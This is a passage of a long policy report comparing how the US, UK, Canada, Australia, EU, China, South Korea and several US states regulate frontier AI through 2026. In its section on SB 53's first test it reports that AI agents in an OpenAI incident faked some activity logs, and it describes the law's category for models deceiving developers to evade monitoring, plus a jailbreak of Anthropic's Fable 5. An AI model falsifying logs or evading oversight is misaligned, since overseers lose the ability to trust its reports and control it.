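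The administration met this difficulty when it tried to remove state AI laws. It backed a ten-year ban on state regulation, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to the newsletter AI Central. The administration then tried methods that did not need Congress. The Wilson Center describes a December 2025 order that set up a search for state laws to challenge and linked the search to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws. These challenges are slow because a court needs a legal reason to strike down a state law. California's SB 53 took effect in the same month the task force was created.

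### What a Democratic Senate can change

Democrats won control of the Senate from Republicans in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January 2027. They will chair its committees, including the commerce committee now led by Ted Cruz, and decide which bills reach a vote. They can call officials and company executives to testify about safety tests. They can also bargain for AI provisions in the annual spending and defence bills, which Congress has to pass in some form.

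The result makes it harder for Congress to override state laws. In 2025 supporters of the ten-year ban put it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. From January they will need Democratic votes even to pass a budget bill.

But a Democratic majority cannot pass a licensing law alone. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats also controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024, but it never voted on licensing. The issue isn't purely partisan either, as the proposals from Hawley, a Republican, show.

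The Senate cannot stop a president from issuing or revoking most executive orders, so the fastest changes will probably still come from the White House. Policy can also change under the same president. In 2026 Donald Trump, who had ended Biden's reporting requirement, had officials review new models before release.

### The institutes under new names

The US institute lost the tasks Biden's order had given it but kept its legal basis, because Congress had long ago authorised NIST's work on measurement and standards. The institute's first director left in February 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on national security risks and foreign AI systems. The department also asked it to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments.

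CAISI kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that the institute had signed under Biden. *Governments Want Access Before AI Launches*, a post by the compliance company Captain Compliance, describes later agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also give CAISI or AISI early access. The American voluntary testing programme therefore covered more companies under Trump than under Biden, though the Trump administration defined the tests' purpose more narrowly.

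In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to protect the US AI Safety Institute by asking Congress to write it into law by the end of the year. The Senate commerce committee had already approved a bill to do so in July, but the bill never reached the full Senate and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Trump's victory may have hurt its chances in the last two months, but Democrats had controlled the Senate's timetable throughout.

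The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, so no British election explains the timing. It also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation. Ministers may have wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, although they presented the new name as a sharper focus on crime and national security.

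AISI has grown under three prime ministers from two parties. It had about thirty technical staff in spring 2024 and more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026).

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's 2024 election suggests that a change of government was not enough to bring in binding rules. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had said it would not rush to regulate. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill.

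Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate within a year to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a more independent body. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the law by at least another year. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that the plan for compulsory testing had lapsed.

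Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026 without a general election. He abolished the science and technology department, which had run AI policy since 2023, and moved its responsibilities elsewhere. Such a reorganisation can delay a bill because officials have to answer to new ministers and rebuild their teams. But Labour had already gone two years without publishing an AI bill, so the change of prime minister explains little of the delay.

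Burnham raised AI's political standing but left the law unsettled. He gave the AI minister a seat in the cabinet, although *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that, by Burnham's own account, he had needed persuading. He has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

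Ministers have been less consistent about legislation. At Labour's conference in the autumn of 2026, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training itself. Narayan's argument also does not address the use in Britain of powerful models trained abroad, which is a more immediate problem.

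A few days later, in his 12 October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) sounded more willing to act. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he added that no single country could meet the challenge alone. He cited the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833 because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports building up AISI, although AISI, unlike the factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

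On 19 October the government tabled its AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow. Smith, a critic of the amendment, reads it much more broadly, saying that a developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, and that ministers could require tests and sanction a developer that refused. The two descriptions are compatible if the amendment creates a broad power that the government intends to use narrowly. In that case, how strict it is will depend on the rules still to be written.

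*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, and the Commons business committee called in November for a legal right of access to models. Labour had the votes to pass such a law throughout, so neither group needed a change of government to get what it wanted.

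### Canada: an unfinished act

The Canadian government introduced the AI and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the systems' risks. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In late 2023 the government proposed extra duties for general-purpose systems. The act did not require a licence or limit training compute.

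On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. This ended the session and every unfinished government bill, including the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched two months earlier with C$50 million over five years, did not depend on the act and continued.

The bill was already in trouble before the resignation. After two and a half years, a House committee was still going through it clause by clause. Critics objected that the government had left the meaning of "high-impact" largely to later regulations, and that the ministry promoting the AI industry would also oversee it. The Liberals lacked a majority, and an election was due by October 2025 anyway, which left about nine months for the bill to clear the committee, the full House and the Senate.

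The act died when Parliament was prorogued, but the Liberals, who had written it, won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney and chose not to revive it. Their new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that the government would not simply bring back the old bill and would put less emphasis on regulation.

### Australia: a policy dropped without a change of party

The Australian Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails in September 2024 for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to test models before release, monitor them afterwards, keep records and show that they complied. The government asked the public whether it should adapt existing laws, pass a framework law that changed them together, or write a separate AI act. It published a voluntary standard with similar contents on the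 same day.

Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, lost his place in the cabinet soon afterwards. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws could deal with the harms. Ministers announced an Australian AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding, and a week later, in December, the government's National AI Plan dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators.

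Australia comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same party and prime minister stayed in power and the risks changed little, yet the government moved from proposing binding duties to choosing an institute. Husic's departure may have mattered, but a cabinet that strongly wanted binding duties could have had his successor pursue them.

### What elections removed and what they prevented

Turnover removed measures already in force in the United States, where the reporting duty and the AI Diffusion Rule both ended after Trump took office. The other three countries had no binding rules for frontier models that a new government could repeal, so the effect of turnover on such rules is untested there. The safety institutes are the only frontier AI measures that went through a change of leader in several countries, and they survived each time.

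The claim that changes of government stopped measures that would otherwise have passed is much weaker. The best example is Biden's quarterly reporting rule, which his officials could have finished without Congress. Canada's act is another possible example. The claim doesn't fit Britain, where the incoming party promised more regulation than the outgoing one, or Australia, where the governing party abandoned its own plan after winning the election. In the United States, Congress was not about to pass a licensing law when Trump took office.

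An election can also influence governments in other countries. Within eleven months of Trump's return to office, Britain delayed its bill, Canada gave up its act in its old form and Australia dropped its guardrails. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes and regulations burdened American technology companies. But CSIS describes a wider shift at international meetings in the same months, from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of technology. The Australian and Canadian governments publicly explained their decisions mostly by productivity and competitiveness, so the dates alone cannot prove that they were responding to the US government.

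### Would a law cost Britain the best models?

British ministers have more openly cited dependence on access to frontier models as a reason not to legislate. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that legislation could backfire if Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He did not want the law to require independent testing before release, and thought no single country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law to make them go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

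Reynolds argues that Britain has no general-purpose model to match the leading American and Chinese ones, so a company that dislikes British rules can withhold or delay its product. He also argues that a British law cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model in California. Britain might therefore lose useful tools, including those that find security flaws, while the danger remained. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he preferred the existing system, in which bodies such as the communications regulator enforce rules in their own fields.

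Companies do sometimes hold products back. A study by the Centre for the Governance of AI compared the European and American releases of 375 language models. Euronews (2026) reports that companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, and that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. EU users waited 71 days longer for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

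These figures partly support Reynolds, but data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays in the period they studied. Requiring companies to let AISI test a model would also raise different problems from a dispute over whether they may train on people's personal data.

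More recent evidence is less favourable to him. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied by then, although the European Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking them. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, points to a growing pattern of restricting access to models on security grounds, which can shut out a country even if it does not regulate AI.

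A company's threat to leave is also more believable against some laws than others. A developer that earned $40 billion a year in revenue, 3% of it from Britain, would give up $1.2 billion a year by leaving, so it would be very unlikely to leave to avoid a $10 million test. It might leave if ministers could demand changes to its products worldwide or impose fines without a clear limit. It could also stay but delay its British launches, which would cost it much less than leaving and still hurt British users. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against licensing or open-ended liability than against a right to test.

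According to Constantin, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models, which companies now give voluntarily, if Britain created a new regulator. But the White House's request in September put that access at risk even though Britain had no such regulator. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the companies and the American government for weeks to keep it, including at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October.

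In a speech shortly before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. She warned that AI tools could defeat encryption sooner than expected. Reynolds could support testing as a norm and still reject a legal duty to test, but he would then need another way to deal with a company that refuses. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, argued that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer trained it.

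Britain already relied on American models in 2024, when Labour promised binding rules, so dependence on foreign models cannot alone explain why the British government later changed its mind. By early 2025, the American government's attitude had changed, which made that dependence riskier. South Korea passed a binding AI law even though its economy is smaller than Britain's. It has large AI developers of its own, so it would have lost less if American companies had stayed away.

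## Why did the EU, China, South Korea and some US states pass binding rules?

The EU, China, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all put legal duties on AI developers while Britain hesitated, so governments did not choose only voluntary measures. These laws do not necessarily amount to licensing, because a duty can be binding without giving any official the power to refuse permission. A transparency law requires a company to publish or report certain facts, while a licensing law also requires it to wait for approval.

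| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Permission before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with a stricter tier from 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation; in the stricter tier also testing, reducing risks, security and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
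| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same developers | Similar, with faster incident reports | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
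| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies serving Korean users; safety duties from 10²⁶ FLOP | Tell users about AI; assess and manage risks | Science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, registration and content rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Yes |

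The penalties differ widely. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year could owe $1.2 billion in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. In the earlier invented example, where a new model brought in $3 billion a year after costs, a three-hour delay would cost the developer about $1 million. Fines that small can hardly deter a large company, so the American and Korean laws depend more on bad publicity and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking the law.

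### Europe: duties first, fines a year later

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSIS notes that the act describes these four extra duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice, which came out in July 2025.

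Zhang and colleagues explain that the code is voluntary only in a narrow sense, because a company that doesn't follow it must prove equivalent compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still binds it.

Signatories write a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers by what a model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that current models lack, and signatories estimate when their models might reach it, so that the authorities have time to prepare. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. Companies objected that this went beyond the act. Bengio, who led part of the drafting, replied that they should not "grade their own homework", CSIS reports.

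A signatory sends the Commission a report on a new top-tier model but does not wait for approval. The Commission can intervene only once the model is on sale. It can then demand documents, test the model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. British MPs wanted a similar power to restrict or withdraw models when they listed the gaps in the UK's system.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

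The EU did postpone the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place and did not delay the Commission's power to enforce them. The Commission had argued that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, whereas developers of large models already had a code of practice. Politics may also have influenced the decision, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the strictest model duties apply to a handful of developers, most of them foreign.

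### China: approval for a different purpose

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret that description broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after officials had cleared it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered nationally. The Chinese system shows that officials can approve hundreds of AI products without halting the industry, which American critics of licensing had doubted.

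It is less clear whether China's assessments address the dangers described in the commissioned studies. Zhang and colleagues explain that, to pass, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard divides these goals into 31 categories of risk. Its 2024 predecessor required providers to sample at least 1,000 test answers, of which at least 90% had to be acceptable. That pass mark may be reasonable for offensive or politically unwelcome answers, but it would be far too low for instructions on growing a pathogen, because a user needs only one good set.

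This helps explain how China could require approval when American senators had no agreed safety test. Chinese officials were mostly testing for something easier to recognise. They have since paid more attention to catastrophes. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and an official framework includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among the risks. But that framework is not binding, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory.

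The Chinese rule also leaves out some activities that Western supporters of licensing wanted to control. It applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without approval. The rule works like the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues described, but China has no equivalent of their development licence.

### South Korea: a broad law with small fines

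South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. The act combined 19 earlier bills. Much of it promotes the industry, for example by supporting research and data centres. It also gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, which AISI and CAISI lack.

The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. If a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meets the science ministry's other criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, which gives the ministry someone to hold responsible.

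The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. But a developer that neglects its risk assessment faces a fine only if it disobeys that order, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. So although South Korea's rules are clearly binding, in practice they have so far been only a weak exception to voluntary regulation.

### The report that California's governor ordered

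California is the best test of whether a commissioned study can lead to a binding law, because anyone can compare the study with the drafts and the final act. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley to advise him on guardrails for AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June.

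*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify", without arguing for or against any particular bill. Developers know the most about their models, so the report argued that the law should make them disclose what they know and that outsiders should be able to check it. Disclosure was poor at the time. In one index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

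But a company can disclose only what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted independent evaluators, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have less reason to please it. Researchers who looked for flaws risked a ban or a lawsuit under many companies' terms of service, so the report recommended legal protection for them. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds that officials could adjust.

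Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the working group's final report, he added duties for the largest developers. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* states that the additions draw on the group's recommendations. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments based on the report, including mandatory audits. The legislature removed several of these before the final vote.

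| What the report advised | Drafts of July 2025 | Law of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Publish a safety protocol | Kept, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Explain how outsiders tested a model | State their access, their independence and any limits on them | State only how far outsiders were involved |
| Independent checks | Yearly audits from 2030 | Dropped |
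| Legal protection for outside evaluators | Contracted evaluators may report to the authorities | Dropped |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, for a fairly wide range of incidents | Within 15 days, for a much narrower range |
| Thresholds that can adapt | The attorney general may redefine who counts as a large developer | A state department may only recommend changes |

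The act's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, name the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word, including one about policies that "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". Evidence of this kind was missing for the Gladstone plan. Newsom later said in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the law built on the report's recommendations.

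Findings at the start of a law impose no duties, however, and Wiener had already proposed safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection in SB 1047, before the working group existed. The report therefore probably contributed few of the law's basic ideas. Its main contribution may have been to win over Governor Newsom, who had ordered it. The Senate gave final approval to SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The milder bill gained no votes in the Senate, but Newsom signed it, unlike SB 1047. He might have signed an equally mild bill without any report, so while there is good evidence that the report influenced the text, the evidence that the law depended on it is weaker.

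The cuts also show the limits of that influence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators kept most of the disclosure requirements but dropped the audits, so California relies more on trusting what is disclosed than on verifying it.

### What SB 53 can make a company do

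SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. They must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" each release. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

Unlike the White House commitments, SB 53 allows a developer to be fined for breaking its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it did not require the company to keep that commitment.

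Opinions differ on whether this is a good start or too little. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) faults the law for having no ban on deploying unsafe models and no dedicated regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough", and adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

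### The first test

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the first prominent test of the reporting duty. Mission Local reported that about 700 of the company's AI agents took part and that agents faked some of their activity logs. Yet an official from the governor's emergency services office told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

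SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that three clearly did not apply, because they require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

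The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report, because it covered the same kind of deception without the condition about catastrophic risk, as well as any loss of control that damaged property. Legislators narrowed the definitions to satisfy opponents, and in doing so removed the wording that best fitted the first major incident.

There is little evidence about the law's other duties. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The attorney general is investigating the OpenAI incident. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. They could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded, terms that an auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept.

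The incident changed some positions. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also paused some internal work on its upcoming model Astra, which it thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

In September Newsom signed a revived version of SB 813, the certification bill. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the law creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. If someone sues a company that has passed an audit, the court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. Another new law will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but it does not require developers to hire one.

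Newsom then asked for advice on going further, and on 18 November he published the recommendations of a second expert panel. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), the panel recommended compulsory independent audits and a state power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Both ideas resemble those in the bill he vetoed in 2024. They would need new legislation, and even then a developer could release a model without permission and would have to shut it down only if the state ordered it to.

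### New York, Illinois and the White House

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with provisions modelled on SB 53. The final version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

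According to CSIS, the Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York had first included and then removed. The Illinois law is the best American evidence that legislators sometimes require audits despite companies' objections. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two state laws, so the California report has probably had some indirect influence outside the state.

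The Trump administration has tried to stop this spread. Its December 2025 order sought to challenge the state laws in court, put pressure on states through federal grants, and create a federal disclosure standard that might replace their laws. But as Zhang and colleagues note, overriding these laws generally takes an act of Congress. Grants give the president some leverage, though a state may choose to keep its law and give up the money.

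SB 53 also gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and it lets state officials accept incident reporting under an equivalent or stricter federal system. A national law could therefore replace California's rules without litigation, but could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

### What these places had in common

Several governments already had a bill or regulatory system to build on, which helped. The EU could add its duties for general-purpose models to a larger act that was already close to passing. South Korea had 19 bills to combine. In California, Wiener had a bill ready when the working group reported. China's regulator had run a registry of algorithms since 2022. Canada also had a bill under way, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

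Market size is a weaker explanation. Companies are reluctant to leave the EU or China, and California has authority over many developers because they are based there. But South Korea passed a law with a smaller market than Britain's, while British ministers thought their country too dependent on foreign models to risk one. Still, South Korea's fines are so small that no large company would leave to avoid them, so its law is a poor test of what a smaller market can impose.

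A government also needs a legislature that can act, or the power to make rules without one. Democrats had large majorities in California, and South Korea's parties agreed on AI even while they were fighting over the presidency. Chinese regulators could issue their rules without a parliamentary vote. The US Congress struggles to pass laws of this kind. But the ability to legislate is not enough, since Labour had a large majority in Britain and did not use it to pass binding AI rules.

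Outside China, all these laws let developers release a model without government approval. Most of the duties resemble what leading companies had already promised to do. According to SB 53's findings, major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all did so consistently enough to protect the public. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks, and those that don't can lose access to its market.

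These cases are not independent. CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its model. It describes rules that developed together, with the same few companies and experts advising several governments. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European code, and Bommasani helped write both the code and the California report. The rules may agree on safety frameworks partly because so few people gave the advice.

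Voluntary commitments gave legislators an existing practice to write into law. By 2025, they could take a document that several companies already published and require the rest to publish it too. Legislators had no similar practice to build a licensing law on in the West, where no leading developer yet routinely waited for government approval.

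## Did the US reviews of new models in 2026 amount to licensing?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic took new models off the market on the US government's orders, and OpenAI held one back at the government's request. Congress had passed no law requiring either company to get permission for a release. Critics called this de facto licensing because companies were waiting for government approval anyway, while the administration called its reviews voluntary.

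### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it publicly because it was so capable of hacking. The company gave access to the government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies so that they could repair their systems first. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the model reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

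The White House withdrew a draft order on 21 May, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that would work like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
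2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids or banks, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Many reports wrongly described it as a wait before public release. Whether a model is covered also depends only on its hacking ability, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

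None of these steps gives officials the power to refuse a release, and the order states that the section creating them does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal publication Just Security points out that the order also cites no statute that could have supported such a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary review, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

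### Ninety minutes to comply

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for general use. Anthropic had shown the model to the government before the release. According to Axios, Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off both models worldwide.

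On 26 June the department let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. HSF Kramer describes them as the first use of export controls to limit foreigners' access to frontier AI models.

Export controls usually work through published rules that list products and destinations. But the department can also require a single company to get a licence to export a particular product by sending it an "is informed" letter. It can do this within hours because it does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. It had already used such letters to restrict some of Nvidia's chip sales to China. HSF Kramer sees the action against Anthropic as consistent with the department's growing use of these letters.

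The controls can also apply inside the United States. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

Politico reported on 18 June that the restrictions on Anthropic might be illegal. One difficulty is that customers never receive the model. They send it text and get text back, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. Commerce had advised in 2009 that letting foreigners use a remote computer was not in itself an export. The department's powers to send letters were also designed largely for particular dangers, such as a buyer linked to a weapons programme, and applying them to every foreigner goes beyond their main purpose. The unsettled free-speech objections to licensing software could apply too.

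The government would have had a strong defense. Export law gives the executive wide discretion over national security and exempts most of its decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company might lose even with a good argument about what counts as an export. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate rather than sue. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access, but the department lifted the controls within days.

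Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls starkly contradicted the order of 2 June. They contradicted its spirit but probably not its wording, because the clause about licensing limits only what its own section authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on the clause to sue.

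### OpenAI's request from Washington

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June, but instead launched a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did so at the government's request. Altman called it "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards a full release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the company released GPT-5.6 widely the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

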